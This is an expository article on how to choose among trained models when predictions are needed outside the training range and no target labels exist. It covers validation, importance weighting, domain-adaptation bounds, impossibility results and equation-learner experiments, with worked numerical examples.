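# Choosing a model to extrapolate when the target regime has no labelled data

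## What it means to choose a model for inputs outside the training range

In statistics and machine learning, model selection means choosing which of several trained models to use. A standard procedure called validation works fairly well for this when the new inputs will resemble the old ones, but the choice is harder when they will not. An engineer may have measured a machine over a limited operating range and need predictions beyond it, where data for checking a model are rarely available, as *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) points out. *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?* (Yousefzadeh and Cao, 2022) gives the medical example of a model trained on patients aged 25 to 60 that has to make a recommendation for someone older or younger.

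The candidate pool is the set of models to choose from. A label is the correct output for an input, either a measured number or a class. The training regime is the range or distribution of inputs from which the labelled data come. The target regime is the range or distribution of inputs, outside the training regime, on which the chosen model will have to work. No labels are available for the target regime when the model is chosen. A model's extrapolation error is its average error in the target regime.

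### What ordinary validation measures

In ordinary validation, the practitioner sets aside a random part of the labelled data, trains every model on the rest, and computes each model's average error on the part set aside. This average is the interpolation validation error, and the practitioner chooses the model with the lowest one.

Choosing a model by its average loss on held-out examples works when those examples come from the same source as the future inputs. Write ℓ(g(x), y) for the loss of model g on input x with label y, p for the distribution of the training regime and q for that of the target regime. The held-out average estimates E_p[ℓ(g(x), y)], the expected loss under p, but the practitioner wants the model with the smallest E_q[ℓ(g(x), y)]. More held-out data make the estimate of the loss under p more precise, but they do not make it an estimate of the loss under q. D'Amour, Heller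 and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, accordingly treat validation as a guarantee only about future data from the training distribution. Martius and Lampert (2016), in *Extrapolation and learning equations*, note that choosing a model with a hold-out set or cross-validation rewards interpolation quality, which is the wrong criterion if the model must extrapolate.

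The model that fits best inside the training range is sometimes, but not always, the best one outside it. A pool often contains many models that fit about equally well, and then tiny differences in fit, or luck in how the data were split, decide which one is used.

### A worked example: a cosine and its polynomial

Martius and Lampert, who study a neural network that learns formulas, illustrate the problem with cos(x) and the first terms of its power series, 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24. Suppose the true function is the cosine, the training inputs are evenly spaced on [−1, 1], and each measurement has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the level they used in their simulations. The last column of the table gives the gap for a quartic with the best possible coefficients for that interval.

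| x | cos(x) | 1 − x²/2 + x⁴/24 | Gap | Gap after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5403 | 0.5417 | 0.0014 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | −0.4161 | −0.3333 | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| 3 | −0.9900 | −0.1250 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 4 | −0.6536 | 3.6667 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

Inside the training range, the two formulas differ most at the very edge, where the gap is about a seventh of the noise. At x = 4 the polynomial is useless because it exceeds 1, which a cosine never does.

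The usual way to compare two formulas on noisy data is by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the observed data. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, each point gives the true formula an expected advantage of (gap)²/(2σ²), where the gap is the difference between the two formulas' predictions. The leading term of the gap is x⁶/720, and the mean squared gap over the training range [−1, 1] is about 1.44 × 10⁻⁷. With σ = 0.01, the average advantage is 0.00072 per point. A total advantage of 5, which corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1, therefore takes about 6,950 points from the training range (6,740 if one keeps only the leading term).

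That is an average, and individual samples vary around it. With 100 held-out points, the polynomial has the lower validation error in about 42 percent of samples, so choosing by validation error is close to choosing at random. The figure falls to about 27 percent with 1,000 points and about 6 percent with 6,950.

Candidate models' coefficients are usually fitted to the data rather than fixed in advance, which makes the models much harder to tell apart using that data. The best quartic on [−1, 1] follows the cosine so closely that the same advantage of 5 would take about 1.5 million points, yet it still misses the cosine by 3.9 at x = 4.

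A single measurement at x = 2, however, would separate the original pair about as well as roughly 48,000 points inside the interval, because the gap there is eight times the noise. The missing information is outside the range, where the practitioner has no labels.

### Leaving the range and shifting within it

Terms like "distribution shift" cover two different situations. In one, the target inputs stay within the region the training data cover but are distributed differently across it. In the other, some target inputs lie where there are no training data. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* by the support of a distribution, the set on which its density is above zero.

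Importance weighting is the standard remedy for the first situation. It multiplies each labelled example's loss by the ratio of the target density to the training density at that input, so that the weighted average equals the target loss in expectation. In the cosine example, if the target inputs were concentrated between 0.9 and 1, the points near that end would get heavier weights. At x = 3 there are no labelled points to weight. Fang and colleagues prove that when the target support extends beyond the training support, the weighted loss is lower than the true target loss for every classifier, because it omits the uncovered part. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) gives the example of a sample with no women, which no reweighting of the men can repair.

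With one input variable, it is easy to see whether a new point lies outside the training range. With many variables, the natural extension of the range is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that above about 100 dimensions a new point almost never falls inside the hull. For points spread uniformly in a ball of dimension d, the number of examples needed to keep new points inside grows like 2^(d/2)/d, which is around 10¹³ at d = 100. By this definition, image classifiers extrapolate on almost every image, including those they classify correctly. Lying outside the hull is therefore weak evidence that a model will fail, and Yousefzadeh and Cao warn against equating it with being out of distribution.

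The opposite mistake is to treat interpolation as extrapolation. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) built more than 700 tests by withholding whole groups of materials, such as every compound containing a given element. In most of the tests, the withheld materials lay in regions that the remaining data covered well.

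The problem is harder when the target inputs differ along a direction that never varied in training, such as temperature when every measurement was taken at 20 °C. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) calls this case hyperpolation. The training data contain no information about the variable's effect, so any prediction of that effect has to rest on something other than the data.

### What can stand in for target labels

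Without target labels, the practitioner has to rank the candidate models by a proxy for their expected extrapolation error. Which proxies are possible depends on what other information is available.

In the case with the least information, the practitioner has only the candidate models and labelled data from one regime. They can compare the models' validation errors on interpolation, prefer simpler models, or hold out the outer edge of the training range as a small-scale test of extrapolation.

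Knowledge of the system helps a good deal in choosing between models that fit the same data. D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemic forecasting. In a standard model of an outbreak, infections at first grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine this growth rate but not β and D separately. Infections grow at 0.2 per day if β = 0.3 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.7 and D = 2. However, the first pair implies that about 30 percent of the population is infected at the peak, and the second implies about 4.5 percent. Early case counts can hardly distinguish the two pairs, but clinical data on how long patients stay infectious can. In physics or engineering, a conservation law, a symmetry or a known limit may serve the same purpose.

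When the labelled data come from several domains, such as different hospitals or styles of image, the practitioner can withhold one domain at a time, train the candidate models on the rest, and compare their performance on the withheld domain. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) explains that this method assumes the known and future domains are all drawn from a common distribution over domains. If the future domain is not drawn from that distribution, the comparison is not a reliable guide to which model will perform best on it.

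Finally, unlabelled target inputs may be available, such as scans from the new hospital without diagnoses, or sensor settings without readings. With these, one can run every candidate model on the real inputs and check its confidence, or how much the candidates disagree. They also show how far the target regime is from the training regime. Martius and Lampert assume that even these inputs are missing, as they are for a robot arm that may one day move faster than it ever has.

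A practitioner may well have several of these at once, but each still needs an assumption about how the target regime relates to the training regime. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard model selection as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model.

### Regret and rank correlation

To test whether a proxy works, a researcher takes a case where target labels exist, hides them while selecting a model, and then uses them to evaluate the choice. Two scores are commonly used for this evaluation.

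Selection regret is the chosen model's error in the target regime minus that of the best model in the pool. *Which Model to Transfer?* (Renggli, Pinto and colleagues, 2020) defines it using accuracy instead of error and lets the selector return a shortlist, in which case regret is calculated from the best model on the list.

Rank correlation compares the whole pool's ranking by the proxy with its ranking by target error. Spearman's version, for n models without ties, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 genetic predictors of eye pressure that performed almost equally well on British participants in a large medical database. The rank correlation between the predictors' performance on British participants and on non-British participants was only 0.135.

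The two scores can point in opposite directions. Take five invented models and two invented proxies:

| Model | Target error | True rank | Rank by proxy 1 | Rank by proxy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.65 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 0.70 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.75 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Proxy 1 ranks the models correctly except for swapping A and B, so its rank correlation is 0.9. But it picks A, whose error is six times that of B, for a regret of 0.50. Proxy 2 has a rank correlation of zero, yet it picks the best model. A pool with one correct formula and several approximations to it can easily have errors like these. *The Challenges of Hyperparameter Tuning for Accurate Causal Effect Estimation* (2023) recommends using rank correlation and regret together, since reordering the models that were not picked changes the correlation but not the regret.

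In real pools of models, the proxy that ranks candidates better can also choose a worse one. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, measured target accuracy for all 64 candidate settings of an image classifier on each of eight tasks. One proxy was the average accuracy over withheld domains; another subtracted the spread between domains from that average. The plain average ranked the settings better, with a mean rank correlation of 0.82 against 0.75, but chose worse ones, with a mean regret of 2.1 percentage points against 1.2. Ordinary validation beat both, with a correlation of 0.87 and a regret of 0.9 points. Because there were only eight tasks and the accuracies were noisy, the ranking of the three proxies should not carry much weight, but the reversal is clear enough. Kwon, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Good Rankings, Poor Choices?*, report a similar case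 among 43 models that match images to text. On a traffic-sign task, the method with the better ranking scores chose a worse model than their own method did.

For someone who will deploy one model, regret is the score that matters. But a regret of two points is minor if the candidates' accuracies span forty points and serious if they span three, so Kwon and colleagues also divide regret by the range of accuracies in the pool, after discounting unusually weak models.

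### Search failures and selection failures

The target error of the chosen model is the error of the best model in the pool plus the selection regret. The first term is large when training never produced a good model (a search failure), and the second is large when the pool contained a good model that was not selected by the proxy (a selection failure). If the pool for the cosine example held only quartics, the best of them would have zero regret but would still be badly wrong at x = 4, and only a wider search could reduce that error, since a better proxy would still have only quartics to choose from.

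Studies that report only the final model's error don't separate how well the search found candidates from how well one was chosen. The distinction matters most in symbolic regression, which fits data by searching for both the structure and the coefficients of an explicit formula. The search typically returns a Pareto front, the set of formulas for which no other is both simpler and more accurate. In one of its tests, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (2023) counts a run as correct if the true expression appears anywhere on the front. That test measures only the search, and the user still has to pick the right formula from the front.

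In *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) isolated errors in model selection. They started from a known formula, replaced random parts of it, and refitted the results until they had 100 altered versions that each fit the noisy training data better than the true formula did. They then added the true formula to the candidates, so a wrong choice can only be a selection failure.

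## What theory allows without target labels

Adding a function h that is zero throughout the training regime to any candidate model g leaves its predictions on labelled inputs unchanged, so g + h has the same training error and interpolation validation error as g. In the target regime, h can be anything. If h there equals c times the difference between the true function and g, the mean squared error of g + h is (1 − c)² times that of g, so varying c can produce any error from zero upwards. A score computed only from predictions in the training regime therefore puts no limit on extrapolation error.

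Adding h to the true function instead of to the models is closer to the practitioner's position. A system that follows the cosine on [−1, 1] and then shifts to the quartic would produce the same labelled data as a system that follows the cosine everywhere. The candidate models and their scores would be the same in both cases, but a different model would be best.

Such functions can arise in ordinary experiments. Suppose a laboratory has tested two drugs separately and wants to predict their combined effect. The labelled data lie on the two axes of a dose chart, where the product of the doses, x₁x₂, is always zero, so averages along the axes carry no information about an interaction of that form. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) studies this design, with training inputs only on the coordinate axes and test inputs anywhere in the box they span.

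A complexity penalty can distinguish g from g + h because it depends on the formula as well as the predictions. But it favours the right model only if the true function is the simpler of the two, and relying on the penalty means assuming this about the target regime.

### Models that agree only approximately

Real candidates usually differ a little inside the training range, and enough data will reveal the difference. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on how reliably any rule can use this difference to identify the true function. Let ε be the root-mean-square gap between two possible true functions over the training regime, σ the standard deviation of the noise and n the number of labelled points. Any rule for deciding between the two functions has probability at most Φ(√n ε / 2σ) of being right when the true function is the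 one it identifies less reliably, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

For the cosine and its power-series polynomial, the limit on the success rate is about 58 percent with 100 points, 73 percent with 1,000 and 94 percent with 6,950. Plain validation error already reached these rates in the worked example, so no other rule applied to the same data could have done better. For the cosine and the refitted quartic, the limit is about 55 percent even with 10,000 points.

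The same formula shows that two models that diverge enormously outside the range may be easy to tell apart inside it. Aguilar and colleagues compare x² with 4^(x−1) on the interval from 1 to 2. The functions are equal at both ends, and at x = 10 one is 100 and the other 262,144. Inside the interval, their gap is nearly as large as the noise of 0.2, so ten points already raise the limit to about 93 percent. To know whether two models can be told apart, practitioners have to compare the gap inside the range with the noise.

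### A bound on target error

The best-known positive result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to classifiers with two classes. For every model h in a class H, with probability at least 1 − δ,

target error(h) ≤ training-regime error(h) + ½d + 4√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m) + λ.

The first term is the model's true error in the training regime, which ordinary validation estimates. The second is half of d, a divergence between the two sets of inputs. Any two models in H disagree on some fraction of the inputs in each regime, and d is twice the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs of models, so it can be estimated without labels. The third term accounts for the error in estimating d from m unlabelled inputs per regime, where v is the VC dimension of H, a measure of how flexible the class is.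 The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of training-regime error and target error that any single model in H achieves.

The proof compares h with h*, the model that attains λ. In the target regime, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there exceeds their rate in the training regime by at most ½d. In the training regime, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and ½d gives the bound.

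For models that split a line at a threshold, ½d is 0.1 when training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and target inputs over [0.1, 1.1], which is small enough for the bound to be useful. If the target inputs are spread over [1, 2] instead, ½d is 1, because thresholds at 1 and 2 always agree on the training inputs and always disagree on the target inputs. The bound is then uninformative, since an error rate cannot exceed 1. Flexible model classes reach this point after a smaller shift, because they contain more pairs of models that agree on the labelled data and disagree elsewhere. The sampling term is also large, adding 0.57 to the bound with v = 10, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each regime.

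The last three terms of the bound are the same for every model in the class, so ranking models from one class by the bound gives the same order as ranking them by error in the training regime. λ also depends on target labels, so nobody can compute it when choosing a model.

One popular response is to reduce the divergence by training the model on features that make the two regimes look alike. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a counterexample in which such features and a small training-regime error do not lead to a small target error. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, give a two-dimensional case in which the regimes do not overlap and the share of one class differs slightly between them, by 2ε. The training objective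 is the sum of training-regime error and divergence. A complicated nonlinear map of the inputs reduces this objective to zero, but the resulting classifier is wrong on every target input. The best linear map has the smallest possible target error but a slightly worse objective, 2ε, so choosing between the two by the objective would select the nonlinear map.

### Why neither condition can go

Small d and small λ together are enough for learning to succeed. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that the covariate shift assumption cannot replace either condition, though practitioners often hope it can. Under this assumption, the distribution of labels at any given input is the same in both regimes. The theorems cover every learner that receives labelled examples from the training regime and unlabelled inputs from the target regime, including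 rules for picking a model from a pool.

The first theorem applies when, on some part of the input space, the sets of inputs that the models assign to class 1 form a nested family of more than two sets, as they do for thresholds. For every ε > 0, there are a labelled training distribution and a distribution of target inputs on which any learner can fail. For every learner and all sample sizes, some labelling of the target satisfies covariate shift and keeps λ at or below ε, yet the learner's target error is at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2. The second theorem has the same conclusion with a divergence of at most ε in place of the small λ, and it holds for any class of finite VC dimension on an infinite input space.

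The construction behind the second theorem places points at equal small steps along a line. The odd-numbered points belong to the training regime and all have label 0, while the even-numbered points belong to the target regime. The two sets are so finely interleaved that no threshold can separate them, so the divergence is tiny. Suppose the even points could either all have label 0 or all have label 1. The learner receives the same data in both cases, and its target error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so it must be wrong at least half the time in one of them. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no input occurs in both regimes. For the same reason, the assumption rules out no target labelling when a practitioner extrapolates beyond the range of the data.

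Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that the number of samples required grows without limit as the input space grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the regimes are related. But in some settings most of those samples can be unlabelled target inputs, so unlabelled data provably help when the assumptions hold.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) showed in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating a given model's accuracy is, in general, no easier than learning a good model. Even if one knows the complete joint distribution of inputs and labels in the training regime and the complete distribution of target inputs, the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable only if this information, together with assumptions about the shift, determines the distribution of target labels at each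 input. Therefore, no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

They illustrate this with two normal distributions, and some concrete values show what it means for selection. Let class 0 be centred at −1 and class 1 at 1, both with standard deviation 1 and equally common in training. The target inputs follow a mixture with 90 percent of its weight on the lower bell curve. This may have happened because class 0 has become more common (label shift), or because inputs on the left have become more common while the meaning of each input stayed the same (covariate shift). Compare a classifier that splits at zero with one that always answers "class 0":

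| Classifier | Error under label shift | Error under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Split at zero | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Always class 0 | 10.0% | 28.0% |

The labelled data and the unlabelled inputs are the same in both columns, but the better classifier differs. The regimes overlap completely, so leaving the training range does not cause this failure.

### Importance-weighted validation

Under covariate shift with overlapping regimes, importance weighting can correct the validation error. Write w(x) = q(x)/p(x) for the weight at input x, where p and q are now the densities of the training and target inputs. For a model with expected loss ℓ(x), the target error is

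∫ ℓ(x) q(x) dx = ∫ ℓ(x) w(x) p(x) dx,

and the right-hand side is an average over the training regime, which the mean of the weighted held-out losses estimates. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved that the leave-one-out version of this estimate is unbiased for the risk of a model trained on one point fewer, whatever the loss function, model or training method. Several of the scores for unlabelled target inputs build on this estimate.

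An unbiased estimate may still vary too much to be useful. Let the training inputs follow N(0, 1) and the target inputs N(m, 1). The weight is then w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2). Its mean over the training regime is 1 and its mean square is exp(m²). A common approximation treats n weighted points as worth n divided by the mean squared weight, which here is n·exp(−m²). For 10,000 labelled points:

| Shift m, in standard deviations | Effective sample size |
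|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,788 |
| 1 | 3,679 |
| 1.5 | 1,054 |
| 2 | 183 |
| 2.5 | 19 |
| 3 | 1.2 |

The loss of effective sample size compounds across inputs. If 20 independent inputs each shift by half a standard deviation, 10,000 points have an effective sample size of about 67. Practitioners usually check for this by estimating the effective sample size from the weights in their own sample, but that estimate is too high at large shifts. At m = 3, the mean squared weight comes mostly from inputs around x = 6, which a sample of 10,000 will practically never contain, so the estimate will typically be a few dozen instead of one.

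The method works when the shift is moderate. In a simulation by Sugiyama and colleagues, the training inputs had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while the test inputs had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.25. By the calculation above, the 150 labelled points had an effective sample size of about 10. The task was to choose one of eleven settings for fitting a straight line to a curve. Over 1,000 repetitions, the mean test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with the weighted version. Choosing by the test error itself gave 0.069, so the weighted version's selection regret was only 0.008. The small effective sample was enough because the settings differed a lot in target error.

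Sugiyama and colleagues call this "weak" extrapolation, meaning prediction where there are few training points rather than none. When the ranges are disjoint, the ratio is undefined at every target input because it involves dividing by zero. At every labelled input the ratio is zero, so every candidate gets the same score, zero.

The correction also depends on the covariate shift assumption holding. In an example from *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, with one value chosen for its adjustable width, training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and have label 1, except between 0.7 and 0.9, where the label is 0. The target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The best threshold predicts 0 there without weights and 1 with them. Weighting therefore cuts the target error from 1 to 0 if the target labels match the training labels in that range, but raises it from 0 to 1 if they are reversed.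 Nobody can tell which case holds from the labelled or unlabelled data available when choosing the model.

### Substitute labels

If target inputs are available, another model can also label them. *Pseudo-Label Validation for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* does this and then ranks the candidate models by ordinary validation on those labels. Its main theorem is that the quality of the selection depends on the bias of the pseudo-labels, not on their variance.

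Suppose candidates are scored by squared error against a substitute label, which is the true value f plus a systematic error b and independent noise. The expected score of candidate g is then E(g − f)² − 2E[b(g − f)], plus terms that are the same for all candidates. The noise appears only in those shared terms, so it doesn't change the expected ranking, but the bias favours candidates that err in the same direction as the model that made the labels. Chuang and colleagues have a similar result for a set of "check" models that stand in for the truth. They estimate a model's target error as its largest disagreement with any check model, and this estimate is off by at most the target error of the worst check model. Outside the training range, then, the practitioner needs at least one model that already extrapolates well, and has to know which one it is.

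### What assumptions buy

Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, measure the strength of an assumption by its extrapolation uncertainty. This is the largest disagreement, at points up to a distance δ outside the training regime, between two members of a model class that agree inside it. It is zero for linear functions, 2Lδ for functions whose slope is at most L in absolute value, and infinite for functions known only to be increasing. The cosine's slope is at most 1 in absolute value, so knowing this limit still leaves a spread of 4 at x = 3, twice the cosine's entire range.

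An analytic function equals its power series around every point. Its exact values on any interval determine it everywhere it extends, so if every model in the class is analytic and the true function is among them, perfect data on an interval are enough to identify it. *ANGLE* (2026) uses this fact to extend predictions of angles beyond the training inputs.

The guarantee fails when the data contain measurement error. Trefethen (2019), in *Quantifying the ill-conditioning of analytic continuation*, proves that if the values are known only to an accuracy ε, however small, there is no limit on the function's value at any point outside the measured region. There is a limit if the function also stays below a known bound in a known region of the complex plane, but accuracy then falls with distance. Demanet and Townsend (2016), in *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions*, derive the rate for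 equally spaced data on [−1, 1] and prove that no procedure can do better asymptotically. For 1/(1 + x²), one of their examples, data accurate to six digits give fewer than two accurate digits at x = 1.2 and none at x = 1.41, ignoring constants. The curve looks smooth there, but the function becomes infinite at two points in the complex plane, which limit the extrapolation and which measurements on the real line do not show directly. Noisy data cannot test whether a function is analytic, because analytic and non-analytic functions fit any finite sample equally well.

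Assuming a narrower class of functions allows better extrapolation, provided the class is right. Aguilar and colleagues trained two identical networks on sin(x) between −π and π and tested them from π to 3π. The network that received x as its input had a relative error of 155.9 percent. The one that received sin(x) and cos(x) had an error of 0.3 percent, the same as inside the training range. For a function of several periodic inputs, setting the assumed frequency 10 percent too low raised the error outside the training range from 0.008 to 0.258 but lowered the error inside it from 0.008 to 0.004. Choosing the frequency by the error inside the range would therefore have favoured the wrong one. A partly correct assumption could also increase the error. With four interacting inputs, treating only some of them as periodic gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 for a network that assumed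 no periodicity.

Most regression models assume Y = g(X) + η, where the noise η is added to the output. Shen and Meinshausen consider Y = g(X + η), where the noise is added to the input. If the largest training input is 1 and the noise sometimes adds 2, some observed responses are values of g at 3. The practitioner does not know which ones, but can recover g by fitting the whole distribution of responses at each input rather than only its mean. If g is strictly increasing or decreasing and twice differentiable, and the noise is unbounded, the distribution of responses is identifiable at every input, including those outside the training range. Under the same conditions, the usual model has infinite extrapolation uncertainty.

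This assumption is partly testable on the training data. When g is curved, noise on the input makes the spread of responses change with x, whereas noise on the output leaves it constant. But the data cannot establish that g stays monotone beyond the observed responses, or that the noise keeps behaving the same way. Shen and Meinshausen acknowledge that finite samples also contain only a finite range of noise. When trained on air-pollution data from only the lowest quarter of one pollutant's readings, their method predicted well for some distance past the boundary and then drifted, while predictions from ordinary networks with the same architecture scattered widely. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) adapts the definition of extrapolation uncertainty to language models by measuring how far a new text prefix is from those in training.

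**Linear effects of interventions.** In *Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation*, Saengkyongam, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2023) assume that an action A (such as a drug dose) changes an intermediate quantity Z (the resulting blood level), which affects the outcome Y (a symptom). They prove that the average outcome at each observed dose does not determine the outcome at an unobserved one. They then assume that the dose acts linearly, Z = MA + V, where V is natural variation independent of the dose, and that Y = ℓ(Z) plus noise, where ℓ may be any curve.

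Regressing Z on A gives M, and the residuals give V. Because V varies, patients on ordinary doses sometimes have blood levels typical of a high dose, so we can learn ℓ at those levels from their outcomes. The expected outcome at a new dose a is the average of ℓ(Ma + V). This identifies the effect of every dose if V can take any value and a further condition holds on how A and V vary together. The same is true when we observe only a noise-free, one-to-one transformation of Z.

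If Z is measured, plotting it against A shows whether their relationship is linear over the observed doses, but not beyond them. If V follows N(0, 1) and the noise in Y is independent of V, changing the dose enough to shift Z by three standard deviations produces the covariate shift in the previous table. There, 10,000 patients give an effective sample size of about one unless ℓ is also smooth.

**Separate causes.** *SEDGE* (2026) considers two attributes that never occur together in the data. If each observed feature depends on only one of them, the distribution for the unseen combination is the product of two distributions that the data contain. If some feature depends on both attributes, the combination is not identifiable. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) concludes more generally that extrapolation requires assumptions tying unseen attributes to observed ones. In the drug example, trials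 of each drug alone cannot show whether some symptom responds to both in combination.

**Invariance across environments.** With labelled data from several hospitals, one can assume that some relationship between inputs and labels is the same everywhere, including at the next hospital. A model that relies on the colour of the stain will perform well at one hospital and poorly at another, which is a reason to drop it. If the hospitals differ enough, comparing them can identify which relationships are stable among them. Aguilar and colleagues point out that a single training regime offers no such comparison. The data can show that a relationship changes between known hospitals, but they cannot confirm that a stable one will hold at a new hospital. Invariance also does not extend the range of the inputs. If the patients at ten hospitals are all under 60, the relationship between age and risk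 may be identical at every hospital, but the data will still not determine the risk at 75.

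## Equation-learning experiments that pick the simplest formula that fits

One way to narrow the class of functions is to allow only formulas built from a few familiar operations. Many of these formulas will still fit the labelled data, and an old rule is to choose the simplest. In 2016, Martius and Lampert combined the two ideas in a neural network called the equation learner, and several later methods build on its design.

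### How the equation learner works

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small units. In a standard network, every unit applies the same function, such as tanh, to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. In the equation learner, some units return the sine of the weighted sum, some return its cosine, and some return it unchanged, while others multiply two weighted sums. The 2016 version also had S-shaped sigmoid units, but training usually switched them off. The last layer adds up the results. If most of the weights are zero, one can follow the remaining connections from input to output and write the network as a formula.

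Training has to produce those zeros. The quantity it minimises is

(1/N) Σ ‖ψ(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖² + λ Σ |w|,

where ψ is the network, the first sum runs over the N training points and the second over the weights w. The second term pushes weights towards zero, and λ sets how hard it pushes. Martius and Lampert leave this penalty off for the first quarter of training, because weights that shrink too early tend to get stuck at zero. They then switch it on, and most of the connections disappear. For the last twentieth of training they switch it off again, hold every weight smaller than 0.001 at zero, and let the others adjust, since the penalty would otherwise leave the surviving coefficients too small.

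Martius and Lampert train the network repeatedly with different penalties and sizes to produce a set of candidates. In the simplest task, they used nine values of the penalty strength λ and three numbers of units, giving 27 candidates per run. They rank the candidates by interpolation validation error (r_v) and by number of active units (r_s), then choose the one with the smallest r_v² + r_s². A unit counts as active if the product of the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights exceeds 0.01.

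The experiments use the number of units as a proxy for a formula's complexity. The cosine is simpler than its power-series polynomial by this measure, as intended. The cosine needs one unit, while the polynomial needs two, one to square x and one to multiply x² by x²/24 − 1/2.

### Tests on formulas the network can represent

The first test used a pendulum. The inputs were its angle x₁ and angular velocity x₂, and the outputs were x₂/9.81 and −sin(x₁). Martius and Lampert trained on 1,000 points with both inputs between −2 and 2 and noise of 0.01, then tested on a square twice as wide with the training region cut out. Over ten runs, the equation learner had a mean root-mean-square error of 0.016 on this test, against 0.364 for a standard network with tanh units. Inside the training range, the errors were 0.010 for the equation learner and 0.014 for the standard network, both near the noise.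 One of the trained equation learners computes 0.103x₂ and sin(−x₁), which is correct except for a coefficient about 1 percent too high.

Three harder tests used formulas with four inputs, each between −1 and 1 in training and between −2 and 2 in the far test:

- F-1: y = ⅓[sin(πx₁) + sin(2πx₂ + π/8) + x₂ − x₃x₄]
- F-2: y = ⅓[sin(πx₁) + x₂cos(2πx₁ + π/4) + x₃ − x₄²]
- F-3: y = ⅓[(1 + x₂)sin(πx₁) + x₂x₃x₄]

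The table gives mean errors inside the training range and in the far test. Its last row is for a pendulum hanging from a moving cart.

| Task | Equation learner, inside | Equation learner, far | Standard network, inside | Standard network, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.364 |
| F-1 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.920 |
| F-2 | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.490 |
| F-3 | 0.010 | 0.350 | 0.010 | 0.400 |
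| F-3, no cosine units | 0.010 | 0.011 | – | – |
| Cart and pendulum | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.010 | 0.195 |

The errors inside the range are nearly the same everywhere, so they are almost no help in predicting the errors outside it. But the large gaps in the first three rows come mostly from the class of functions, not the selection rule. A network of tanh units levels off far from the data and cannot continue a sine wave, so the standard pool contained no good model to select.

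Testing the selection rule would require applying several rules to the same pool of equation learners, and Martius and Lampert do not report such a comparison for these tasks. Their most direct evidence is a plot for a robot arm with three joints. The networks were trained on swings of up to 90 degrees and tested on swings of up to 180, and those that extrapolated best were both sparse and accurate on the validation data.

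### A shorter formula that was wrong

On F-2, the rule chose a formula with five active units, although the true formula needs at least six. The hard part of F-2 is the product x₂cos(θ), where θ = 2πx₁ + π/4. The chosen network had no second hidden layer in which to multiply x₂ by a cosine, and used two shifted waves instead. Martius and Lampert's printed version of the two terms does not vanish at x₂ = 0, as it should, but the coefficients match a standard identity:

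[sin(θ + cx₂) − sin(θ − cx₂)]/(2c) = cos(θ) · sin(cx₂)/c.

For small cx₂, the right-hand side is close to x₂cos(θ). With c = 0.41, 1/(2c) is 1.22, which is close to the printed coefficient of 1.21. Inside the training range, the resulting error in y is about a third of the noise. At x₂ = 2, where the far test ended, the factor multiplying the cosine is 1.77 when it should be 2. This factor never exceeds 2.42, so at x₂ = 4 it is about 40 percent too small. Near x₂ = 7.7 it falls to zero.

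The low far error of 0.026 therefore depends on where the test stopped. Martius and Lampert don't report whether the six-unit formula was also in the pool, so the failure may have been in selection or in search. Either way, the unit count favoured the wrong formula, because a product with a cosine needs one more layer in this network than two waves side by side. The simplest formula depends on which units are available and how they connect.

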